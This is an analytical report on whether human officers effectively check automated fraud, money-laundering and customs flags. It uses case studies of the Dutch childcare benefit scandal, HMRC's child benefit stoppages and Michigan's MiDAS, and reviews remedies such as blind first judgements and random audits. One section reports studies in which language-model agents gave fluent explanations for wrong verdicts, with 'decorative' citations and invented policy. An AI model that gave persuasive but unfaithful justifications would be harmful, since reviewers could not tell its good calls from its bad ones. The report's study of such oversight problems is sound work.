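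Banks learn mainly which of their reports were weak. Every three months the UIF sends them lists of reports it considers irrelevant or low-risk, based partly on whether investigators showed interest. The lists it sent in 2025 contained 29,644 reports, a fifth of those it had analysed in the periods covered. The lists come late. A bank heard in October about reports the UIF had analysed between January and March. By then the analyst who escalated the student's payment may have handled thousands of other alerts.

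In spring 2026 the UIF also sent new feedback forms to financial businesses that had filed at least 100 reports in the first half of 2025. In 2024, 114 of the 1,096 businesses that filed any reports filed at least 100 during the year, and these 114 accounted for 91% of all reports.

None of this feedback covers alerts a bank closed. If the student was laundering money and the analyst believed an innocent explanation, the bank will probably find out only if the police come across the account in some other way.

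### A better share of useful alerts

Banks can also improve the alerts at the start of the chain. OCBC, a bank in Singapore, tested new software for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a paper by the bank's own staff, reports a month of live use with three full-time analysts.

The bank's old system used fixed rules, such as a limit on payments to new recipients. The new one combines 280 features of a customer's account and behaviour into a single score. It learned from police seizure orders and earlier decisions by the bank's analysts.

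| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |
| Unconfirmed alerts (calculated) | about 82 | about 33 |

This is a large improvement, if it lasts. Analysts confirmed twice as many mules and spent less time on customers they ended up clearing. But the trial covered one bank for one month, with no control group, and criminals had little time to adapt. The analysts also saw the model's score and an AI-written explanation before they decided, so some may have confirmed an alert because the explanation was persuasive. The paper reports no separate check of their verdicts.

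The 89% also doesn't measure how many mules the software missed. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but the analysts have time for only about 100. Suppose it scores 25,000, and the analysts review 100 and confirm 89 mules, so 89% of the alerts are useful. If 0.1% of the remaining 24,900 cases are also mules, the bank misses about 25 and finds 78% of all the mules. If 1% are, it misses about 249 and finds only 26%.

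Zhang and colleagues estimate that the model finds about 82% of mules, but they tested it only on cases that analysts had reviewed. The figure therefore leaves out any mule who was never flagged by the old rules or the new model and never suspected by an analyst.

Simulated data avoid this problem because the researchers know which payments are laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) tested a similar model on about 1.4 million artificial transactions, of which about 1,697 were laundering. The model raised 72 alerts, and 64 of them (also 89%) were correct. It missed the other 1,633 laundering transactions, or 96% of the total.

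A crude set of rules found 525 but raised more than 152,000 alerts, more than any bank could read, and only one in 290 was correct. The model's result shows that a system can miss almost everything even when a high share of its alerts are useful. It does not show that OCBC's software misses as much, because Nahimana and Gaba deliberately set the model's threshold high to keep the workload manageable.

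### Cash at the border

Launderers can avoid banks by carrying cash. Travellers who enter or leave the EU with 10,000 euros or more in cash must declare it. In Italy, the Guardia di Finanza and the Customs and Monopolies Agency check whether they do. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Guardia di Finanza carried out 26,149 checks on cash and other means of payment at the borders. It found 10,813 violations and about 677 million euros in illicit movements.

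Ordinary travellers can hardly commit four violations for every ten checks, so officers must be choosing whom to check, or recording a check mainly when they already suspect something. As with the bank's alerts, the rate doesn't show how many travellers walked past with undeclared cash.

The customs agency now wants AI to help with these controls. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Customs Agency* describes the agency's 2026 to 2028 agreement with the economy ministry, which extends its use of AI from incoming shipments to cash movements, starting with pilot projects. The agency finished recruiting engineers, mathematicians and physicists at the end of 2025 and plans digital training for its staff. It has had a unit coordinating the technical and legal side of AI since February.

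On the role of officials, the agreement promises "governance, oversight and accountability in the use of tools and data". This commits the agency as a whole but does not specify what an officer at the airport may do. Officers might have to search every traveller the software flags, or might be free to let some go after a few questions. They might also lose the freedom to stop a nervous traveller the software has not flagged, as Belgian officers have with containers.

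## Cases in which authorities acted on wrong flags

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration and Britain's HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) run customs in their countries. Both have also paid benefits to families, and both withheld benefits from families who were entitled to them. Official investigators later examined the agencies' files and questioned their staff, so we know more about what the reviewing officials could see in these cases than in most customs alerts.

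### The Dutch childcare benefit model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance, based on what parents declare, and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents who have received too much must repay the excess.

From 2013 the office used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications its staff would check. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score from 0 to 1, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications from each month's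 batch. The office also said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8.

The office did not tell these staff why the model had selected an application. The regulator found that the staff could not see which indicators had produced the score, and the tax administration confirmed this in writing. The staff could see the application, including the applicant's nationality. They could compare it with other records or ask the parent for documents, and the payment could be delayed while they checked. If they approved the application, the office paid the benefit and any arrears.

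The office had a person check each selected application, but that person knew only that it was among the month's riskiest, not what had raised its score. An official who knew that the cause was the distance to the childcare centre could have asked about it and closed the case. Without that information, officials had reason to keep looking until they found a problem. Childcare paperwork includes contracts, hours and payments, so a small mistake was probably easy to find.

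### What the law and management added

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office could reclaim everything it had paid a family over a mistake as small as a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share of the costs. *Unprecedented injustice*, the parliamentary inquiry's report to the House of Representatives of the States General, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. The highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

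The approach hit poor families hardest, because the state reimburses up to 96% of their childcare costs but only a third for families with high incomes. If childcare costs 15,000 euros a year, a poor family receives 14,400 euros and pays the remaining 600 itself. If it pays only 500 of that, it has to repay all 14,400, while a high-income family that is also 100 euros short has to repay 5,000.

Management made this worse. If parents whom the office had labelled as fraudsters owed more than 3,000 euros, it assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Those parents could no longer repay in instalments.

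None of these rules came from the model. The office's director told the regulator that the model was meant to catch mistakes early to spare parents large repayments. Under different rules, the same flag might have led to a phone call and a corrected form.

Many families also came under suspicion through a separate team that looked for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. Its investigations began with tips from the police, local health services or other tax departments. The team sometimes looked up the risk scores of the parents involved, but the tax administration said the model did not select the team's cases. Officials also searched by nationality on their own initiative. After a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, the office investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

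The model also discriminated by using Dutch citizenship as an indicator and giving non-citizens a higher score. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that the tax office treated dual nationality as a risk, but the regulator found that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Under the law, the test for foreign applicants is whether they live in the country legally, but the model had no indicator for that. The office removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had objected to it.

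By a rough calculation, the model's selections could account for at most about a fifth of the victims. The Dutch government told the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that compensation had exceeded 1.7 billion euros by the end of 2025, averaging about 40,400 euros per recognised parent. That implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims, out of about 69,500 parents who applied. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent staff about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. The one-fifth figure assumes that the office wronged every one of those applicants.

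The true share could be higher, because the 0.8 rule may have sent more applications to staff. But the calculation supports Amnesty International's description of the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal.

### How the Dutch case came to light

In April 2017, the regulator received a tip about the use of nationality. That July, the tax administration told it that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for checks. The benefits office's director withdrew this statement in April 2019. The national ombudsman had meanwhile criticised the office's harshness towards 232 families, and journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter. The parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

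Responsibility fell mostly on institutions. The regulator held the finance minister responsible for the unlawful use of data in the benefits case and imposed a fine of 2.75 million euros (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). A later fine of 3.7 million euros concerned a separate blacklist of suspected tax fraudsters, which covered more people. One part of the state paid both fines to another. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

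Compensation is a poor measure of the harm, because every recognised parent receives at least 30,000 euros. About 60% received exactly that. In a July 2026 letter to parliament, the junior finance minister acknowledged press reports that some parents may have received more than they had lost (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026).

### British families who seemed to have emigrated

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but HMRC may not hear from them between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after a family emigrates. To find such families, it asked the Home Office to compare its claimants with airline data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened next.

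The Home Office flagged parents who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. But the airline data recorded planned journeys, including some that passengers never made, and Britain does not collect border-control data on people who leave. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived.

HMRC therefore added a check in its 2024 pilot. Experienced staff searched its payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the parent was still working in Britain, and dropped the case if they found any. Otherwise, they stopped the benefit at once and asked the parent for proof of residence.

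HMRC planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the full programme. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff, whom it considered too inexperienced to judge the payroll records. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after the benefit had stopped. The Home Office data also covered five years instead of the previous 12 months, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the programme had begun.

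| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527, before payments stopped | 5,327, after payments stopped |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Payments wrongly stopped (calculated) | 1,411 of 3,656 (39%) | 14,156 of 23,794 (59%) |

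By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that it had wrongly stopped payments to 14,156 claimants. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives an earlier count of around 13,700. The number may rise further because the undecided cases include 507 parents who asked HMRC to reconsider after it judged them ineligible.

Both outcomes in the table are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to parents who did not reply, so some of the "ineligible" may have been entitled to the money but missed the letter. From the autumn, HMRC also let parents confirm their residence by phone without documents, and a few of these parents may really have moved abroad.

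Stopping payments before asking families any questions did at least as much damage as dropping the payroll check. If HMRC had run the restored check first, it would have spared 5,327 families and stopped payments to 18,467. Of those 18,467 families, 8,829 were eligible, so about 48% of the stopped payments would still have been wrong.

Faulty Home Office data misled officials about parents' travel. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes one mother who was in hospital with sepsis when she was supposed to be on a flight. About 800 of the flagged parents lived in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin and over the land border, so the data showed them leaving but not coming back.

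The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who took a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023. He flew both ways through Heathrow, but HMRC had no record of his return. The pilot scheme's 12-month limit would have excluded a trip that old.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff stopped each payment. Unlike the Dutch reviewers, that person knew why the system had flagged the family. But without the payroll records, little in the procedure could have shown that the flag was wrong, so in most cases even a careful review could hardly have changed the decision.

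### How HMRC found out

HMRC tracked how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but it had no direct measure of how claimants were treated. Formal complaints about child benefit checks did not rise, but phone calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. This was partly because there were more open cases, but calls per open case also tripled.

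Families also went to journalists and members of parliament. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that the first accounts came from hundreds of households in Northern Ireland, and later ones came from across Britain.

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it still opened 5,240 new cases in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening cases at the end of the month. It then trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, having considered the full check too difficult for them in May. By mid-November they had used the simpler check to restore 5,327 payments.

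HMRC apologised, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. It restarted the programme on a small scale in March 2026, restoring the payroll check as the first step and stopping no payments at the outset.

HMRC's internal auditors found that the programme had no senior owner and that staff had made important decisions at too low a level, without formally assessing the risks. The government board that approved the data sharing did not know about the dropped check because HMRC had not told it. The rules did not clearly require HMRC to do so.

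### With almost no human check

Michigan removed officials from most fraud decisions on unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS system compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they did not match. It could then find the claimant guilty of fraud without anyone reading the case. The state later reviewed about 40,000 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which an official had played some part, and about 44% of those were wrong. Officials may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. But the 44% error rate shows that an official's involvement can give little protection against false accusations of fraud.

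### Comparing the causes

Withholding the reasons for a flag did more harm in the Netherlands than in Britain. Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer, so they could not correct it. HMRC told British parents by letter that they seemed to have left the country, a claim that was easy to understand and often easy to deny. This probably helps to explain why the British error came to light within weeks, while the Dutch one took years.

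The wrong flags in Britain came mainly from bad data, where a booking counted as a departure. The Dutch model had a subtler problem because it learned from applications that officials had classed as incorrect. If they had done so over a missing signature, the model would learn to flag families who were likely to forget one. Its scores could then accurately predict which applications officials would class as incorrect, but still be poor evidence of fraud.

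Financial targets played a clearer part in the Dutch case. The tax administration had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason to reclaim money even when the suspicion was weak. HMRC had forecast first-year savings of £128 million, based on finding 20,475 ineligible claims. This forecast may have encouraged it to expand quickly, but the National Audit Office attributes the dropped check to staffing.

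Both agencies made the flagged person prove the flag wrong. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, but it asked flagged families for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family's doctor. For trips to most European countries, it sent parents a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC's payroll records already showed whether the flag was right for thousands of these parents.

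Some mistakes took much longer to correct than others. HMRC had settled 76% of eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into 2026. Some Dutch families spent years in disputes with the tax administration, and the courts supported the all-or-nothing approach for most of that time.

The amounts at stake mattered at least as much as the delay. At current rates, a British family with two children loses about £45 a week while its benefit is stopped, or £450 over ten weeks, and gets the money back if HMRC made a mistake. A Dutch family could suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. The harm was therefore worse in the Netherlands mainly because of what the authorities did after a flag. There is no good evidence that the Dutch flags were less accurate than the British ones.

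### What case reports cannot show

Investigators wrote these reports because something had gone badly wrong. The reports do not cover programmes in which reviewers corrected a risk model's mistakes, because such programmes do not lead to parliamentary inquiries. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often human review fails.

These cases may not cover all the failures. HMRC's pilot wrongly stopped payments to 1,411 families, 39% of those whose money it stopped. There was no scandal, and HMRC used the pilot's results to justify the larger programme. That programme became a scandal partly because it affected ten times as many families, enough to attract attention. If a customs service wrongly holds the goods of 50 small importers a year, journalists might never report it.

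The reports are also biased towards cases where authorities relied too much on flags. Families who lose their benefit complain, but nobody complains about a payment that should have stopped, so an inquiry prompted by complaints will rarely find too little reliance on flags.

The causes of failure are also hard to identify from failed programmes alone. Suppose investigators study ten failed programmes and find that eight hid the reasons for a flag from staff. If 80 of 100 successful programmes also hid them, the finding is no evidence that hiding the reasons contributed to the failures. Investigators would have to examine the successful programmes to find this out, and they seldom have a reason to.

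Even within one case, the causes are hard to separate. In a single rollout, HMRC dropped the payroll check, lengthened its letter and used five years of data instead of one. The restored check shows how many families its removal affected, but no similar figure exists for the other two changes.

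## Measures to make officers' checks effective

HMRC fixed its programme partly by having staff check one more record before they stopped a family's payments. Other measures change the order in which officers work, test their attention, or send them to inspect cases that the software did not flag. Researchers have tested some of these measures much better than others, and most take up officers' time, which the software was supposed to save.

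### Reasons an officer can check

A specific reason with a link to the source record gives an officer something to check, which a score alone does not. In Madagascar, only comments with exact references of this kind led inspectors to record more fraud.

Many systems offer a different kind of explanation, a list of the features that moved the score most. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested such lists on three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. The analysts judged 500 purchases in each condition, of which about 15% were fraudulent, matching the real rate. In one control condition the list contained random features, and in another it contained irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

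| What the analysts saw | Average time | Revenue lost through mistakes | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 79 seconds | 9.5% | 12% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 8.9% | 24% |
| Data, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 58 to 67 seconds | 9.7% to 11.6% | 27% to 36% |
| Data, score and random features | 56 seconds | 9.0% | similar to score alone |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62 seconds | 9.7% | similar to score alone |

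The differences in lost revenue are not statistically significant. The real explanations made analysts slower and more confident but did not improve their decisions, and nonsense explanations worked about as well. The score itself saved time. The averages seem to include ten minutes for each purchase an analyst referred to a senior colleague, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer referrals.

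The test had only three analysts, and they all saw the explanations last, when they may have been learning to ignore them. In an earlier test with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the results favoured explanations, but half of the purchases were fraudulent, and mistakes on cheap and expensive items counted equally.

These lists describe how the model arrived at its score, whereas the useful comments in Madagascar described the goods. That is probably why the lists and comments had such different effects, though no study has compared them directly. Specific reasons cost more to produce, with the valuation advice in Madagascar costing about 250 dollars per declaration.

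### Explanations written by AI

A language model can turn a case file into a few fluent paragraphs that may persuade an officer even when the conclusion is wrong. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave an AI agent 60 uncertain cases from a simulated payment service, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, an ordinary fraud model's score, the accounts' connections and similar past cases before giving a verdict with a written reason. It was right in 39 cases, compared with 43 for a rule that treated every score of 0.5 or more as fraud.

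The agent departed from the model's score eight times, and six of those changes were mistakes. In one case, a fraudulent payment sent a large sum to an empty account that had received money from nine senders, and the model's score was 0.68. The agent mentioned the nine senders in its explanation and called the score the strongest evidence, but it concluded that the payment was legitimate because the closest past case was legitimate.

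Sharma used Llama 3.3, which is much weaker than current models, so newer agents would probably make fewer such mistakes. But all eight changes came with a coherent explanation, so a reader could not have told the two good changes from the six bad ones by the quality of the writing.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes safeguards for money laundering alerts. For evidence retrieval, software collects a small file of numbered items, such as the customer's profile, the transactions and the bank's own rules, and the language model may cite only those items. Another program checks that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match, and returns faulty text for correction.

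The second safeguard is a counterfactual check, which means changing or removing a fact and running the model again. If the explanation presents a transfer to a high-risk company as decisive, removing that transfer should change the recommendation. If it doesn't, the citation was what Torres and colleagues call "decorative".

| | Language model alone | With evidence retrieval | With both safeguards |
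|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that refer to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Explanations that adjust properly when key evidence disappears | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Rate of invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were truly suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

Retrieval brings most of the improvement in citations, and the counterfactual check does the most to make explanations reflect the real grounds for the recommendation. Even with both, about a quarter of explanations failed the test of whether they reflected those grounds. The data were synthetic and no human reviewers took part, so the results do not show whether officers would make better decisions.

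Both safeguards compare the explanation with the file, so neither can find a mistake in the file itself. In the HMRC case, the explanation "The parent flew out in May and there is no record of a return flight" would have passed every check. The safeguards also require running the model several times per alert, and Torres and colleagues suggest keeping the full procedure for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts.

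### Judging before seeing the score

Officers who see the score first can anchor on it, meaning that they adjust too little from that starting point. The remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see the score, then let them revise it.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see an AI system's advice before or after making their own judgement. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. The wrong advice made people less accurate, especially those who saw it before judging.

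Part of this result follows from the design, because advice cannot mislead people who have not seen it yet. An agency needs to know whether the final decision improves, and two experiments that Agudo and colleagues summarise are more useful for that. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier ingredients for a meal handled wrong AI advice better if they had answered first, though they still followed it too often. In one by Green and Chen, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Asking people to judge before they see the advice therefore has fair support, but from laboratory tasks rather than from officers at work.

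Recording a first judgement also lets the agency measure over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong output.

If a first judgement takes one minute, the 5,750 alerts in the earlier customs example would add 96 hours, or 5%, to the 1,917 hours of careful review. A targeting officer who has only one minute per declaration would not have time for this. The officer must also make the first judgement without knowing what the software concluded, which is impossible if the queue contains only flagged cases. Adding some unflagged cases would solve this. The trial in Pakistan similarly hides the original clearance channel from inspecting officers.

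The design of the screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A screen on which one click accepts an alert but a dismissal needs a written reason could have the same effect on officers. The EU's new customs code creates a similar imbalance, since national services must explain only the recommendations they reject. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the imbalance, though officers would have to type more.

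### Tests with known answers

Airports can test screeners' attention during ordinary work with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether their response was right. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the method lets screeners see threat images more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance.

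People miss rare threats partly because they search less thoroughly when threats are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when only about 2% of images contain a target, people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there than when half of the images contain one. They also raise fewer false alarms. Inserting test threats into the images may therefore help screeners find more real threats partly by making them suspicious of more harmless bags, so an agency should track both the real threats found and the false alarms.

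A customs service could insert test declarations that contain a known violation. Some should carry a false alert and others a false all-clear, because analysts in the phishing trial did much worse with false all-clears. The system must remove each test before anyone contacts a trader. The tests must also look like ordinary cases, or officers will learn to spot them.

Test results measure a team's detection rate more precisely than an individual officer's. If an officer finds 16 of 20 test violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If a team finds 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Ranking or punishing officers on a handful of tests would therefore be unfair. The tests also cover only the kinds of violations the agency already knows about, so they cannot show whether officers would notice a new method of smuggling.

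### Inspecting what the software did not flag

Random inspections can reveal new methods of fraud, and many customs offices already set aside a few. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed a systematic way to combine them with inspections of likely frauds. In their method, officers mostly inspect the goods a model rates most suspicious. They choose the rest to explore, either at random or by picking varied goods about which the model is uncertain.

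They replayed 0.42 million, 1.93 million and 4.17 million imports from three African countries over four or five years. In the third country, where 10% random exploration more than tripled the revenue, the records show how the model went wrong without exploration. It selected about 411,000 items from only 1,392 importers, while the mixed strategy reached several times as many importers. The mixed strategy passed over about 62% of those 411,000 items. Only 5.9% of those passed-over items were fraudulent, compared with 8.2% of all the country's imports and about 21% of the items both strategies selected.

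One importer had brought in 59 consignments, eight of them fraudulent, without an inspection. An exploratory check then found a small fraud, and after retraining, the model detected larger ones from the same importer. The mixed strategy led to inspections of 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of occasional fraud. Without exploration, the model would have led to inspections of only 74 of them.

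Choosing goods for exploratory checks by uncertainty raised barely more revenue than choosing them at random (at most 58% of possible revenue, against 57%), so Kim and colleagues advise agencies to start with random selection. The best share of exploratory checks was 1% in one country and 30% in another, and exploration brought no gain on a short set of synthetic data. Kim and colleagues also assume in their replay that traders do not react, but real smugglers might notice the random checks and change tactics.

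Later work builds on this in two ways. Revelas and colleagues propose selecting insurance claims for investigation at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim rated at 20% is then ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2%, but neither is certain to be chosen or skipped. In their simulations, the model learned the true pattern this way. *GraphFC* links inspected declarations to uninspected ones so that the model can learn more from few inspections. That may improve its predictions, but officers still need to look inside some of the uninspected containers.

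Inspections that measure how much fraud a model misses need a different sample from exploratory inspections that help train it. Officers can estimate the fraud rate among unflagged goods by inspecting a plain random sample of them. Goods chosen because the model is uncertain about them are not typical of unflagged goods, so officers cannot apply their fraud rate to the rest without adjustment.

In the earlier customs example, 1,000 random checks of unflagged declarations would find about two frauds. The number the software missed could then plausibly be anywhere between about 20 and 680. This estimate is poor, but if the software had missed 2,000 frauds instead of 200, the same checks would find about 21, which is a clear difference. The checks would delay about 998 honest traders, but an agency can reduce the delay by checking documents first when the likely violation would show up in them.

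### Automating only where audits support it

Agencies can also use random checks to decide which cases need no officer. Deng's *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (August 2026) proposes that fraud teams let software act alone only where recent random audits show that its error rate is below a fixed limit, and leave all other cases to analysts.

In a simulation with real online payments, the system could approve a group of payments automatically only if no more than 2% were fraudulent. On one day, it had results for 6,643 randomly audited payments with low scores, of which 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.9%, which was still within the limit, so the system could approve low-scoring payments. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they still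 reviewed 24% of the total. The evidence did not justify blocking any payment automatically.

The audit results were 15 days old on average, and fraud may have increased since, so managers have to set an allowance for each day of age. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would add 0.15 points, bring the total to 2.06% and rule out automatic approval at that score. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate without assuming how fast it can change, so the guarantee fails if managers set the allowance too low.

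More auditing does not always reduce analysts' workload. With audits of 5% of payments, analysts had to review 27% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. With audits of 10%, they reviewed 23%. With audits of 30%, they reviewed 38%, because the audits themselves took up their time.

Deng simulated the audits on public data sets, none from customs. But a green channel is already a form of automatic approval. Few customs services could produce the evidence this method requires. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one released declaration in 1,000 is fraudulent, a service would need nearly 3,000 random checks without finding any fraud. The law may also rule out automation whatever the audits show, as EU law does for matches on air passengers.

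### Time, authority and a second opinion

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that agencies give officers training and enough time, let them override the software without fear of consequences, and not make them scapegoats when the system fails. Most of this is advice based on cases and earlier research, and the paper does not test whether agencies that follow it make fewer mistakes.

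Formal authority to change an automated result may not be enough to make officers' checks effective. In Poland's employment service, for example, software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help from 2014 to 2019, and advisers could change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

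The evidence is mixed on whether giving officers more time makes their checks more effective. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the literature on time pressure inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task. An agency could test this in its own work by setting a longer time limit for randomly chosen alerts. More time will help only if officers can use it to gather information, for example by phoning the importer.

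Officers also need protection when they dismiss an alert for a good reason and the alert turns out to be right. A supervisor could judge the decision by what the officer knew at the time, using the reason on file. Where bribery is a risk, the agency should have someone else review a random share of dismissals, and a larger share of those involving a lot of money, so that this protection doesn't also cover corrupt officers.

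The EDPS recommends training officers with examples of the system's mistakes, and cites research in which such exposure reduced automation bias. The effect has limits, however. The airport screeners who missed more knives when software marked the wrong object had received a warning and 66 practice images beforehand. What officers practise may matter too. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, a laboratory study with 60 participants, reports better detection after training without threat items.

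A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between a reviewer who sees the first decision and one who judges the case without knowing it. The latter's opinion is more independent.

In the earlier customs example, the first officer wants to hold 720 fraudulent consignments and 495 honest ones. Suppose a second officer is also right nine times in ten, and the two officers' mistakes are independent. If the office holds only the consignments both officers want to hold, it holds 648 fraudulent ones and about 50 honest ones. The share of correct holds rises from 59% to 93%, but the second check takes another 405 hours and lets 72 more frauds through. It is worthwhile for seizures and criminal referrals, which can ruin an innocent person, but hardly for a request for an invoice. The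 gain will be smaller if both officers find the same honest traders suspicious.

All these measures work better if officers learn how their cases ended. Officers should also be told whether the inspection tested the reason for the alert, which Belgian first-line officers often do not know.

### Figures an agency could publish

Five figures would let outsiders judge whether officers' checks work, without revealing the rules that smugglers would like to know.

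| Figure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fully inspect a random sample of alerts and count those that are correct | It ignores violations that raised no alert |
| Misses | Inspect a random sample of unflagged cases | Small samples give very wide ranges |
| Override rate | Count the alerts on which officers depart from the recommendation | It does not show who was right |
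| Accuracy of overrides | Inspect a random sample of dismissed alerts | It looks high whenever violations are rare |
| Review time | Record the median and the share of very short reviews | A file can stay open while nobody reads it |

An override rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it proves nothing on its own. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. In Catalonia, officials disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, although Agudo and colleagues report that just 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk did reoffend. Such rare disagreement may reflect blind obedience, but the 3.2% presumably covers all prisoners, including many whom the tool correctly rated as low-risk and about whom officials would be right to agree.

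A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because officers may be checking carefully, receiving bad alerts, or dismissing alerts without reading them. A change in the rate is also hard to interpret. For example, the rate may fall because the software has improved or because officers have stopped checking.

The accuracy of overrides can distinguish between these explanations, but only when compared with a suitable baseline. In the customs example, the careful officer dismisses 4,535 alerts and is right about 98% of them. An officer who dismissed the same number at random would be right about 86% of them, because most alerts are false. Officers whose overrides are 86% correct therefore add nothing. To tell careful officers from those who are guessing, an agency could inspect a random sample of 200 dismissed alerts. It should find about four frauds if the officers are careful and about 28 if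 they are guessing.
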